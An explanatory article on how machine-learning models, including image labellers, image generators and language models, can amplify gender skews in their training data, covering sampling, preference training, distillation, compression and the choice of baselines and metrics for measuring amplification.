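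The reply also depends on what "balanced" means. Bell and Sagun's groups were equal in number and had no link to the correct answers, yet joint training still widened the gap. One group's images were harder, but the data were not solely to blame, because which images are hard depends partly on the network. The distance between two classes' average images explained only about 6% of the variation in how well ResNet-18 told the classes apart, so a developer could not have found the problem by inspecting the data alone.

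## How outputs can become more skewed than the data

In the example of the invented engineers, women are 22% of the engineers in the training corpus but only 6% of the engineers in the model's stories. This is puzzling because pretraining penalises a model for exaggerating a skew as well as for correcting it. A model that fitted its corpus perfectly should reproduce the skew without adding to it.

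### Why a perfect model would not amplify

Let p be the corpus's distribution over the next token after some context, and q the model's distribution. The average loss is

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The first term, the entropy of p, depends only on the corpus, so training cannot change it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far q departs from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p, so the model with the lowest possible loss has exactly the corpus's probabilities. In text sampled one token at a time from those probabilities, women engineers will appear as often as they do in the corpus.

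The conclusion depends on several premises, and each can fail.

| Premise | What breaks it |
|---|---|
| The program draws tokens according to the model's probabilities | A temperature below 1, or always taking the likeliest token |
| Training reaches the lowest possible loss | Limits on the model's size, data or training time |
| Training rewards nothing except predicting the corpus | Preference training, which rewards answers that people like |
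| People use the model that training produced | Compression, or distillation into a smaller model |
| The prompts resemble the contexts in the corpus | Requests for a kind of text that is rare in the corpus |

If only the premise about prompts is false, the corpus average is the wrong baseline, so outputs can differ from it without any amplification. Real amplification can occur if any of the other premises is false.

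### Measuring the increase

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, gave an influential definition of amplification. They worked with programs that label pictures, which makes the comparison simple, because a researcher can count the labels in the training data and the program's own labels in the same way. For an activity or object o and a group g, the bias score is

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ_g′ c(o, g′),

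where c(o, g) is the number of pictures that combine o with g, and the sum runs over all the groups. Write b* for the score in the training data and b̃ for the score in the program's labels for new pictures from the same source. The mean amplification is then

(1/|O|) Σ [b̃(o, g) − b*(o, g)],

where |O| is the number of activities or objects, and the sum covers only the pairs in which b* is above an even split (above 1/2 for two genders). For the invented engineers, b* for men is 0.78 and b̃ is 0.94, an amplification of 0.16.

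The paper's best-known example is cooking. Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training pictures but 16% in the program's labels, so women's share rose from about 67% to 84%. The abstract can mislead because it describes this as a disparity growing from 33% to 68%, which is the gap between women's and men's shares in percentage points. A later paper with some of the same authors says the predictions showed women cooking three times as often as men, but 84 to 16 is more than five to one.

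Cooking was also an extreme case. Across 212 activities, mean amplification was 0.050, and only 46% of the activities showed any amplification. In a second collection of pictures, COCO, the mean was 0.036 across 66 kinds of object, and 66% of them showed amplification. The most skewed activities and objects tended to show more of it.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found faults in this measure. It links an object to whichever gender appears in more than half of the object's pictures, but about 71% of the people in COCO were men. Men appeared in 56% of the pictures with ovens, so the measure linked ovens to men, even though men were scarcer there than in the collection as a whole. When the program exaggerated the real link between women and ovens, the measure recorded a reduction in bias of 0.10. The measure also ignores pairs below the even split, so it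 can miss a program that stops detecting an object in pictures of a group that seldom appeared with it.

A further fault is that the formula mixes two kinds of error. A program may detect an object because of the person's gender, or guess the gender because of the object. Wang and Russakovsky's replacement measures these separately:

BiasAmp→ = (1 / |A||T|) Σ [y Δ − (1 − y) Δ].

The sum runs over every group a in A and every task t in T, such as detecting a keyboard. The indicator y is 1 if a and t occur together more often than they would by chance, P(a, t) > P(a) P(t), and 0 otherwise. With hats for the program's predictions, the change Δ is

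- P(t̂ | a) − P(t | a) for amplification from group to task, and
- P(â | t) − P(a | t) for amplification from task to group.

Pictures with keyboards show why the direction of amplification matters. By the older measure, men's share of these pictures rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. When Wang and Russakovsky separated the directions, they found that the program detected keyboards too rarely in pictures of men (0.20% of them, against a true 0.32%). It amplified the bias by labeling too many of the people with keyboards as men (78%, against 70%). To reduce the amplification, a developer would have needed to fix the gender labeling rather than the keyboard detector.

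When the people in the training pictures were masked, amplification from group to task fell slightly, from 0.001 to −0.005. Amplification from task to group rose from 0.027 to 0.049, because the programs had to guess gender from the surrounding objects. The older measure rose from 0.010 to 0.019, which could be misread as showing that hiding people's gender made the programs more biased.

The same distinction can be made for text, and *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) applies it to generated picture captions. Asking a language model for a story about an engineer tests the direction from task to group, and asking for one about a woman at work tests the reverse. A model could write half its engineers as women and still write most working women as nurses.

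The directional measure can also miss bias. *DPA* (2024) shows with simulated data that the measure stays at zero whenever the training data are balanced, however biased the predictions are. When the data contain no correlation, the formula doesn't define which direction is "more biased", and the changes cancel out.

### Choosing likely outputs

A temperature of T raises the odds between two options to the power 1/T. The table shows what happens to the less likely option.

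| Share at T = 1 | T = 0.8 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 | Likeliest token always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38% | 31% | 12% | 0% |
| 20% | 15% | 6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 10% | 6% | 1% | Under 0.01% | 0% |

Many programs also discard unlikely tokens before they choose one at random. Suppose a program keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once their combined probability reaches 90%. If "he" has a probability of 92%, the program will never write "she" in that position.

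An even split between "he" and "she" stays even at any temperature above zero. But the program adjusts the probabilities of individual tokens, not of groups, so a group can lose share because its members have more varied names. Suppose a model is equally likely to name an engineer as a man or a woman, with the men's half split among five names at 10% each and the women's half among ten names at 5% each. At a temperature of 0.5, each man's name becomes four times as likely as each woman's name, and women's share falls from 50% to 33%. If the program always picks the most likely name, women's share falls to zero.

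Image-labelling programs usually output the most likely label, which is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of zero. If a program were trained on data in which 67% of cooks are women, it would label every cook "woman" in pictures too blurred to show gender.

Wang and Russakovsky found that the cutoff score for labelling a person as a man explained almost all the average amplification in one of the original experiments. In the COCO pictures, 71.2% of the people were men, but the program labelled 75.6% as men. The researchers raised the cutoff, without retraining the program, until it labelled the right proportion as men. Amplification by the older measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Increases and decreases for different objects can cancel out in this average, so amplification for some objects may still have been well above zero.

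Low temperatures are useful when a question has one right answer, because a program that always chooses the most likely answer will usually make fewer mistakes than one that draws at random. They do harm when many answers are acceptable, as with the gender of a fictional engineer.

### Imperfect learning

Even if a program samples faithfully, the model's probabilities may differ from the corpus. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) tested when this leads to amplification, using pictures in which the researchers could set the skew. They divided pictures of ordinary things into two arbitrary classes, positive and negative, and created two artificial groups by inverting some of the pictures. In one version, they inverted 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones. A network could then do fairly well by checking only whether a picture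 was inverted. The researchers used the directional measure, from group to task.

Amplification was greatest early in training, because the networks first picked up the easier clue, whether a picture was inverted. It declined as they learned to recognise the contents, then rose slightly near the end. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the networks had to detect inversion and the contents defined the groups, early training reduced the skew instead. Another experiment blended two pictures, one that determined the group and one that determined the class. The networks amplified the skew mainly when the group was easier to see than the class.

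The smallest and largest networks amplified bias more than mid-sized ones. Hall and colleagues suggest that small networks must rely on easy clues, while large ones have room to use the group as an extra clue that makes them more confident. Strengthening the penalty on large parameters had a similar effect to shrinking the network. The penalty that minimised amplification was nearly three times as large as the one that gave the highest accuracy, so a developer may have to give up some accuracy to reduce amplification.

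Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification. Very small training sets also produced little amplification, probably because networks with too few examples did not learn the skew. The researchers also found no amplification when the data were balanced, but this is weak evidence because their measure is defined so that it is always zero for balanced data.

These networks all sorted pictures into two classes, and the researchers counted each network's most likely answer, so the results mix the effects of imperfect learning and of choosing likely outputs. In language models, imperfect learning could increase or reduce the skew. A poorly trained model that relied on simple cues such as the word "engineer" would write "he" too often. A model too crude to connect pronouns with occupations at all would use "she" for engineers as often as for anyone else, which would usually reduce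 the skew.

Subramonian and colleagues analysed the problem mathematically using ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of features to the data and penalises large weights. Following Bell and Sagun, they divided the gap in error between two groups under a single joint model (the observed disparity) by the gap under separate models for each group (the expected disparity). They call a ratio above 1 bias amplification. For example, if the separate models had errors of 0.10 and 0.14, and the joint model had errors of 0.11 and 0.17, the ratio would be 0.06 / 0.04 = 1.5.

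In their analysis of training time, models with more parameters than examples tended to amplify the gap, and more so as training continued, while models with fewer parameters tended to narrow it. The ratio was close to 1 with very short training or a heavy penalty. Hall and colleagues found the most amplification early in training, but the two results need not conflict, since the first concerns errors and Hall's concerns how often each group receives each label.

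Training one model on both groups can also help the worse-off group. Subramonian and colleagues mislabeled 5% of a set of red digits and 25% of a set of green ones, then trained networks on them. A network trained only on green digits did much worse than one trained only on red, but the gap between the colors was much smaller in a network trained on both, as the theory predicted. The cleaner labels on the red digits helped it read the green ones.

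This theory is a poor guide to why women engineers are scarce in a language model's stories. That scarcity is an outcome disparity, whereas the theory's ratio compares error rates and so concerns error disparity. The ratio can also be large when both gaps are trivial. The theory assumes roughly normally distributed data and a linear model, and the researchers note that nonlinear networks may amplify bias in other ways. Its most useful finding for language models is probably that model size and training time interact, so an experiment with one small model may not predict what a larger one will do.

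### Preference training

A common form of post-training collects people's choices between pairs of answers, fits a reward r to those choices, and trains the model to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting point. In symbols, it maximises

E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where π is the new model, π_ref is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. The best solution gives each answer y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). If one answer's reward is higher than another's by d, training therefore multiplies its odds against the other by exp(d/β).

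Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a case where 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. Under the usual model, the probability that a rater prefers an answer with reward r is e^r divided by the sum of e^r over both answers, so the difference in reward is d = ln(51/49) = 0.04. Suppose the answer preferred by 51% is a story with a male engineer, and 20% of the engineers in the starting model's stories are women.

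| β | Factor in favour of men, exp(0.04/β) | Women among engineers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 55 | 0.5% |
| No penalty | Unlimited | 0% |

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with the penalty, any answer the starting model could give remains possible. Such answers can still become rare, since at β = 0.01 only about one story in 220 would have a woman engineer.

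Preference training can also reduce a skew, because it magnifies slight preferences whichever group they favour. By the same formula, at β = 0.1, raters who chose the woman engineer 53.5% of the time would raise her share of outputs from 20% to 50%.

Researchers disagree about which part of the objective causes the skew. Xiao and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, which carries over the starting model's bias even when the reward reflects people's preferences perfectly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximising reward and argues that the penalty only restrains the effect. Both effects appear in the formula, since a large β preserves the starting model's 20% and a small β lets a tiny difference in reward dominate. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise predicts that a small β leads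 to a narrow range of answers when a model cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly.

Rewards can differ even if raters don't care about the engineer's gender. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters favour typical text, partly because people find familiar wording easier to process. They model the reward as the answer's true quality plus α log π_ref(y), so more probable text gets a higher reward. Among answers of equal quality, the trained model's probabilities are then proportional to π_ref(y)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β. This has the same form as sampling at a temperature of 1/γ. If α equals β, women's share of engineers falls from 20% to 6% without any change to the temperature setting.

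*Verbalized Sampling* tests for this preference using 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters judged the more probable answer more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. However, equally correct answers can differ in clarity, so some of this apparent preference for typical text may be a preference for better writing.

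The estimate also provides little information about gender in long texts, because it uses the average log-probability per token. Suppose "he" is four times as likely as "she" in a 500-token story, and the rest of the story is equally likely either way. The average log-probabilities of the two versions then differ by less than 0.003. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, this difference would change the odds by less than 2%. A preference for typical text could matter much more in short answers, where one word makes up a large part of the text.

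Evidence from trained models suggests that preference training narrows their outputs. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a finding that training on example answers preserved variety while training on preferences reduced it. After preference training, 40% to 79% of the questions in one test each drew answers that all meant the same thing. The paper also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring pattern in model-written fiction, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

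The effect of training on example answers is less clear. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) cites work in which every stage of post-training, including training on examples, reduced the variety of outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that outputs can be more or less varied than the target, and that training on examples can correct both errors.

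A model's outputs can lack variety without being more stereotyped. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) uses the term mode collapse for a model's concentration on the dominant patterns in its data, which often correspond to social biases. But a model that told the same story about a woman engineer every time would have very little variety and would skew the opposite way from its corpus. Researchers therefore have to measure variety and social skew separately.

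### Compression and distillation

Developers often want a smaller model that is cheaper to run. In distillation, they train a "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". If 20% of the engineers in the teacher's output are women, the share in the student's output depends on which of the teacher's outputs the developer uses for training. The figures below assume that the student learns perfectly.

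| What the student learns from | Women in the student's stories at T = 1 | At T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's full probabilities, or its stories at T = 1 | 20% | 6% |
| The teacher's stories at T = 0.5 | 6% | 0.4% |
| The teacher's likeliest word every time | 0% | 0% |

Distillation can thus make the effect of a temporary setting permanent. A user can raise the teacher's temperature back to 1, but a student trained on stories written at 0.5 starts from a share of 6%. Raising the student's temperature to 2 would in principle restore the 20%, but it would also make every other unlikely word more common, including nonsense. If the student's training text had no women engineers at all, no temperature setting would restore them.

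Whether this counts as amplification depends on which corpus the student's stories are compared with. They are no more skewed than the teacher's stories, which the student was trained on, but they are more skewed than the human text the teacher learned from. If the student's stories were then added to another model's training corpus, the process would become a feedback loop.

Compression shrinks a model, for example by deleting parameters or storing them less precisely. Suresh and Guttag noted in their account of learning bias that this tends to preserve the most common features and lose rare ones. If women engineers are rare in the training data, the compressed model may describe a smaller share of engineers as women. Compression does not always amplify a skew, because rounding errors can also move a probability up or down roughly at random. A developer can check by comparing the probabilities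 of "he" and "she" on the same prompts before and after compression.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Remedy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing likely outputs | Sample at T = 1, or adjust thresholds until labels are as common as in the data | More mistakes on questions with one right answer |
| Imperfect learning | Tune the model's size, penalties and training time; add data | Developers need to know people's groups to measure the effect |
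| Preference training | Raise β, reward variety, or correct the preference data | The model may follow raters' wishes less closely |
| Distillation | Teach from the full probabilities or from samples at T = 1 | The student still inherits the teacher's skew |
| Compression | Compress less, or retrain afterwards on the affected patterns | A larger or more expensive model |

Several causes can act at once. For example, if a model starts at 20% women, falls to 14% after preference training, and then writes stories at a temperature of 0.5, the share of women in its stories will be about 3%. Raising the temperature to 1 restores the share to 14%, and only a change to the preference training will recover the rest. Together, these remedies return the model to 20% at best, which is close to the skew of its corpus, so a developer who wants an even split also has to correct the inherited skew.

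For preference training, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a reward for entropy, so that answers preferred by 51% and 49% of raters appear 51% and 49% of the time. In tests on two small models, this reduced the distance between the model's answers and the preferences encoded in the reward by 29% for one and 41% for the other. The method matches answers to raters' preferences rather than to the corpus. If raters were split 51 to 49 over the engineer's gender, nearly half the engineers in the model's answers would be women, far more than in the corpus.

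Users of a finished model can try verbalized sampling, which means asking for several answers, for example five, with a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues report that this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. However, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as simply asking for many answers at once, and sometimes worse. A list of 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers with the simple request and 87% with verbalized sampling.

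Another option would be to let ordinary software make the random choice. A program could ask the model for the share of women among engineers, draw a gender at random with that probability, and then request a story about that character. This would avoid instruction-tuned models' failure to sample properly, which *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces to post-training. The result would still depend on whether the stated share was accurate.

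### Why balanced data may not be enough

Balancing the data may not be enough to prevent amplification, even though an even split seems to leave no skew for any of the causes to amplify. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested this with pictures in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*. They discarded pictures until each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and women, then trained programs to recognise the objects or activities without labelling gender.

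To measure bias, the researchers trained a second program to guess a person's gender from the labels alone. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. If the program guesses well from the true labels, the data "leak" gender. If it guesses better from the first program's predictions, the first program has amplified the link between gender and the labels. To make the comparison fair, they added random errors to the true labels until those labels were as inaccurate as the predictions.

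| Pictures | Gender guessed from true labels with errors | Gender guessed from predictions | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, original data | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 |
| Objects, balanced data | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 |
| Activities, original data | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 |
| Activities, balanced data | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 |

Balancing the pictures by gender made gender harder to infer from the programs' predictions but hardly changed amplification. Wang and colleagues think the programs relied on unlabelled features. Suppose equal numbers of men and women are cooking in the pictures, and children are often present. If children appear more often with women across the whole collection, a program that treats children as a sign of cooking will still predict "cooking" too often for women.

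The result is less certain for two reasons. The balanced set of object pictures was only about a quarter as large as the original, so the comparison changes the amount of data as well as the balance, and the program trained on the balanced set was much less accurate. The second program also received detailed numerical scores from the first one but only yes-or-no labels from the data, and the extra information in the scores may account for some of the amplification in every row.

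The researchers had more success with adversarial training, in which the main program learns to recognise objects while also making it hard for another program to predict gender from its internal features. On the original data, this cut amplification from 9.9 to 4.6 points for objects and from 20.5 to 6.6 for activities, with little loss of accuracy. Combining it with balanced data reduced the figures to 2.5 and 4.6, but accuracy was again much lower because the datasets were smaller. The earlier method from *Men Also Like Shopping*, which adjusts predictions to match the gender ratios in the training data, did not reduce amplification by this measure.

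Balancing has worked better in at least one test on text. Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, trained three language models to detect toxic comments and found that balancing the identity groups in the training data was the most effective way to make the models fairer. They call differences in group size "overamplification bias". They measured gaps in error rates between groups, so their result does not directly contradict the one for pictures.

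Text can also be balanced more thoroughly than pictures. Discarding pictures balances only the features that someone has labelled. Counterfactual data augmentation adds a copy of each text with the genders reversed, so any children in the kitchen appear once with a man and once with a woman. Provided the reversal is complete, this removes the correlation even if nobody has noticed it.

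## Measuring amplification: compared with what?

Researchers calculate bias amplification as the difference between two measurements, one of a model's outputs and one of a baseline. Their choices about how to make each measurement can determine whether the model appears to exaggerate a skew, copy it or reduce it.

### From a corpus to a number

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a base model amplifies the scarcity of women among the engineers in its training corpus. A fictional engineer's gender shows only in the surrounding words, so the researcher starts by counting pronouns, leaving out anyone the text calls "they".

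She then samples 1,000 corpus sentences that mention an engineer. In this invented sample, 156 call the engineer "he", 44 say "she" and 800 don't indicate gender. Women are therefore 44 of the 200 engineers whose gender is clear, or 22%. Next, she has the model continue the opening "The engineer arrived early and" 1,000 times. Of the results, 720 are about a man, 180 are about a woman and 100 are unclear. Women are therefore 180 of the 900 clear cases, or 20%, which is 2 percentage points lower than in the corpus.

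With samples of this size, chance alone could produce a gap of about 6 points in either direction, so the researcher can't yet draw a conclusion from the result. More sentences and more continuations would narrow that margin, but she would still have to decide how to count the unclear cases. If she counted each unclear continuation as half a man and half a woman, the model's share would be 23%, slightly above the corpus share. If she then did the same with the 800 unclear sentences in the corpus, the corpus share would rise to 44%, 21 points above the model's.

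### Four baselines

Even a perfectly measured 20% supports different conclusions depending on the baseline. The figures below are again invented.

| Baseline | Women among engineers | Model at 20% | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | 22% | 2 points lower | What the model adds to the skew of its text |
| Labour statistics | 30% | 10 points lower | How far the corpus and the model together depart from the workforce |
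| People's estimates in a survey | 15% | 5 points higher | Whether the model is more skewed than people's beliefs |
| Even split | 50% | 30 points lower | The whole distance from parity |

This model slightly amplifies the skew of its corpus but is less skewed than the people in the survey. Only the first row measures amplification, while the last row measures total bias, both inherited and added.

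Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, distinguish ideal references, such as equal treatment, from empirical ones, which come from real-world data. The two can give very different results. When they asked GPT-4o mini to write profiles of people with typically male or female names, it made 99.8% of the men and all of the women politically liberal. This is almost perfectly equal treatment of men and women, but it differs greatly from the actual distribution of political views among Americans.

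Even labour statistics, which seem the most objective choice, require someone to match each prompt to an official category. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) compared US workforce figures with 8,000 images of 20 occupations from four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of open image generators. Women are about 29% of American janitors and building cleaners but 89% of maids and housekeeping cleaners, and Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46% for the prompt "cleaner". The models' cleaners were 8% to 20% female, which is 26 to 38 points below that average but only about 9 to 21 points below the figure for janitors and building cleaners.

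Whether the newest of the four versions is an improvement also depends on the baseline. Women's share was on average 27 points below the workforce figure in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 20 points below in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. But the average distance from an even split was almost the same in the two versions, at 28.9 and 29.1 points. The newer version generates more women in jobs held mostly by women, which brings it closer to the labour statistics but can move a job such as nursing further from an even split.

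### Matching captions to prompts

Even with the corpus as the baseline, researchers must choose which part of it to count. The clearest evidence on this choice comes from image generation. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which were trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images.

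For each of 62 occupations, the researchers searched LAION for captions that named it and drew 500 at random. They then had the model produce 500 images for each occupation with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". One program checked that every image, real or generated, showed a single face. Another, CLIP, classified the person as male or female, and the researchers kept only the images on which it was at least 90% confident. For each occupation and prompt, they computed

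A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|,

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. A positive value means that the generated images are further from an even split. The researchers averaged A over the occupations, leaving out any whose skew changed direction, and then over the four prompts.

The first result for version 1.4 was an amplification of 12.57 points. But the captions differed from the prompts. They often mentioned clothes, activities and places, and 59.5% of them stated the person's gender, which the prompts never did. In captions, "president" could mean the head of a business association or a basketball executive, whereas the model responded to the word mostly with heads of state. The researchers therefore converted the captions and prompts into vectors and repeated the comparison with the 500 captions that had the highest cosine similarity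 to the prompts.

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Bare prompts, any captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Bare prompts, captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Bare prompts, most similar captions | 6.76 |
| Bare prompts, most similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |
| Captions used as the prompts, only those without gender words | 2.05 |

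In the first four rows, the model's images stay the same and only the choice of training images changes. That change alone removes about two-thirds of the apparent amplification. The drop was similar for version 1.5, from 12.07 to 3.59 points.

### Why captions mention the unexpected

People tend to state a detail when readers would otherwise assume something else. In the pictures of mechanics, captions stated the gender of 68% of the women and 30% of the men. Sellers of stock photographs probably also want customers to be able to find pictures of female mechanics. Across occupations, the share of captions that contained a female word tended to fall as the share of women in the pictures rose (a correlation of −0.46).

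This habit can make a model seem to amplify bias when it has matched its training data accurately. Suppose that women are 10 of every 100 mechanics in the training pictures. At the rates above, about 7 of the 10 women and 27 of the 90 men have captions that state their gender. The other 3 women and 63 men have captions that just say "mechanic", so women are about 5% of that group. A model that matched this share exactly would respond to the prompt "mechanic" with a woman about 5% of the time, which is half of women's share of all the training pictures of mechanics.

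The figures for engineers follow this pattern. Women were 10% of the engineers in the generated images, the same share as in the training images whose captions, like the prompts, left gender out. They were 40% of the engineers whose captions stated a gender, which brought their share across all the training images to 25%. Comparing the generated images with that overall figure suggests severe amplification.

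### How much amplification was left

The 0.68 points in the fifth row are weak evidence in the model's favour, because more than half of the captions behind that figure stated the gender. The model only had to follow them, which it did 98.4% of the time. The captions without gender words, which gave 2.05 points, are a better test but still an easy one. They can hint at gender by describing the person's appearance, clothes or activity, clues that "a photo of an engineer" lacks.

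With bare prompts, 4.35 points of measured amplification remained after the best matching. The figure was 1.11 for the prompt about a face and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of" someone in the occupation. For two of the four prompts, it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The remaining amplification could be real, or it could reflect differences that the matching missed. It could also come from CLIP, because Stable Diffusion uses part of CLIP to interpret prompts. CLIP's training data are not public.

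Matching the captions tests whether the model learned its data accurately. It doesn't help a user who types "engineer" and gets 10% women from a model whose training pictures contained 25%. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people use. If every caption said only "mechanic", a model trained on the same pictures would draw women 10% of the time instead of 5%.

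### The same problem in text

In *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues made the corresponding measurement for a language model. They studied OLMo 7B, an early Olmo model trained on Dolma, a public corpus of about three trillion tokens. For each of 220 occupations, they took up to 100,000 Dolma documents that mentioned it and counted the gendered words in the sentences where it appeared. Female words outnumbered male ones for only 28 occupations.

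They then gave three versions of the model 23 prompts per occupation, used four sampling settings, and collected 50 responses for every combination, for a total of over 3 million responses. The base version received unfinished sentences, such as "On a typical day, the engineer". The other two versions received requests, such as "Describe a specific person who is an engineer." Of these two, the SFT version had further training on example answers, and the Instruct version had additional training on preferences.

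The researchers' stereotype score is the average distance between women's share in each occupation and 50%, so a score of 0.25 means an average gap of 25 percentage points.

| | Stereotype score | Average change in women's share from Dolma (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.25 | |
| OLMo 7B (base) | 0.35 | −8.5 |
| OLMo 7B SFT | 0.21 | +10.5 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 0.25 | +27.1 |

The base model appears to amplify the skew of its corpus, but the objection about captions applies here too. A Dolma sentence about "the woman engineer" raises women's share in the corpus, and writers have more reason to use that phrase than "the man engineer". Some of the 8.5 points may therefore come from comparing sentences that specify gender in this way with prompts that don't.

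The way the responses were classified could add to the gap. Thaler and colleagues discarded every response that contained both male and female words. If each response mentioned two people, and each person had a 25% chance of being a woman, 56% of responses would mention only men and 6% only women. Discarding the mixed responses would then lower women's share from 25% to 10%. The distortion is smaller if most responses mention only one person, but responses are longer than single corpus sentences, so they have more room to mention a second.

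The sampling settings also matter, because three of the four favoured likely tokens. Thaler and colleagues report that settings and prompt types together explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share. But most of that variation is between occupations, so a setting could shift the share in every occupation and still explain little of it. If shares differ across occupations with a standard deviation of 20 points, a setting that lowered all of them by 5 points would explain only about 1% of the variation.

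Some evidence suggests that the amplification is partly real. If writers' habit of marking the unexpected were the whole explanation, the model should write fewer women than the corpus in male-dominated jobs and more in female-dominated ones. Women's share was 2.7 points higher than in the corpus for cleaning jobs, but it was lower in the other 21 sectors. These include personal care, which Dolma also associates more with women, where it was 5.6 points lower. Discarding mixed responses would not explain that fall either, because it raises the majority's share. OLMo 7B probably leans further towards men than its corpus, but 8.5 points is not a dependable estimate of how much.

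A fairer test would cut corpus sentences off just before the first gendered word, let the model continue them, and compare the genders it writes with those in the original sentences. This would be the text equivalent of using the captions as prompts. Thaler and colleagues did not run this test, though it is feasible because both Dolma and the model are public.

The base model received different prompts than the two post-trained versions, so the swing from −8.5 for the base model to +10.5 for the SFT version combines the effect of training with the effect of the prompts. The further rise to +27.1 for the Instruct version is easier to interpret, because the SFT and Instruct versions received the same prompts.

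### Signed and absolute change

By the stereotype score, the Instruct version is as biased as Dolma, yet women's share in its outputs is 27 points higher. The score is an absolute measure of distance from 50%, like the formula that Seshadri and colleagues used, so it doesn't distinguish shares above 50% from shares below it. The change in women's share is a signed measure, which shows the direction of the change but not whether the result is closer to parity.

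The table compares them in three cases. The shares for OLMo cover engineers, architects and drafters, and follow from the published scores.

| Case | Women in the baseline | Women in the outputs | Signed change (points) | Change in distance from 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma to OLMo 7B (base), engineering jobs | 19% | 12% | −7 | +7 |
| Dolma to OLMo 7B Instruct, engineering jobs | 19% | 70% | +51 | −11 |
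| US workforce to Stable Diffusion XL, hair stylists | 92% | 31% | −61 | −23 |

The two measures agree in the first row. In the second, the model has turned a large majority of men into a large majority of women, and the absolute measure shows only a modest improvement. The hair stylists come from Gupta and Brown, who report both measures. Hair stylists are overwhelmingly women, but most of those in the images are men, and the images are still closer to an even split than the workforce is. Seshadri and colleagues leave out occupations that change direction, which would have removed both the second row and the hair stylists from the average.

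Signed measures have the opposite weakness, because increases and decreases cancel out. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, tested image generators on 75 occupations. Men were 47% of the people drawn by Runway's Gen-4 overall, but 96% of those in stereotypically male jobs and 4% of those in stereotypically female ones. Of the 13 generators, Gen-4 exaggerated the gender segregation in US labour statistics the most.

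Positive and negative signs are also easy to misread. For stereotypically female jobs, Contreras's article gives averages of 22.5% men in the generated images and 17.0% in the US workforce, so the generators drew more men and softened the stereotype. Yet Contreras writes that they drew 5.6 points fewer men. Thaler and colleagues' formula labels any rise in women's share "amplification", so the base model, which reduced women's share, receives a negative value, defined as "de-amplification".

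Most of these problems disappear if a change counts as positive when it goes further in the direction of the baseline's skew and negative when it goes the other way. The base model would then score +7 for engineering jobs and the Instruct version −51, which is clearly a reversal and not a small improvement. Wang and Russakovsky's directional measure follows a similar principle. Even so, no average can fully replace the figures for each occupation.

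### Models compared with people

Many studies of amplification do not use a corpus, often because the developer has not published the training data. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, asked four models about ambiguous sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late". With "she", the models were 6.8 times as likely to choose the stereotypically female occupation as the other one. With "he", they were 3.4 times as likely to choose the stereotypically male one.

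Kotek and colleagues compared these choices with people's ratings of how male or female each occupation seems, and with US labour statistics. The choices followed the ratings more closely. For sentences with "he", the rank correlation was 0.67 for the ratings and 0.50 for the statistics. For "she", the figures were 0.49 and 0.46, a difference too small to mean much with so few occupations. The researchers also concluded that the models amplified stereotypes about women, because with "she" the models chose female-typed jobs more often, and male-typed jobs less often, than either the ratings or the statistics would predict.

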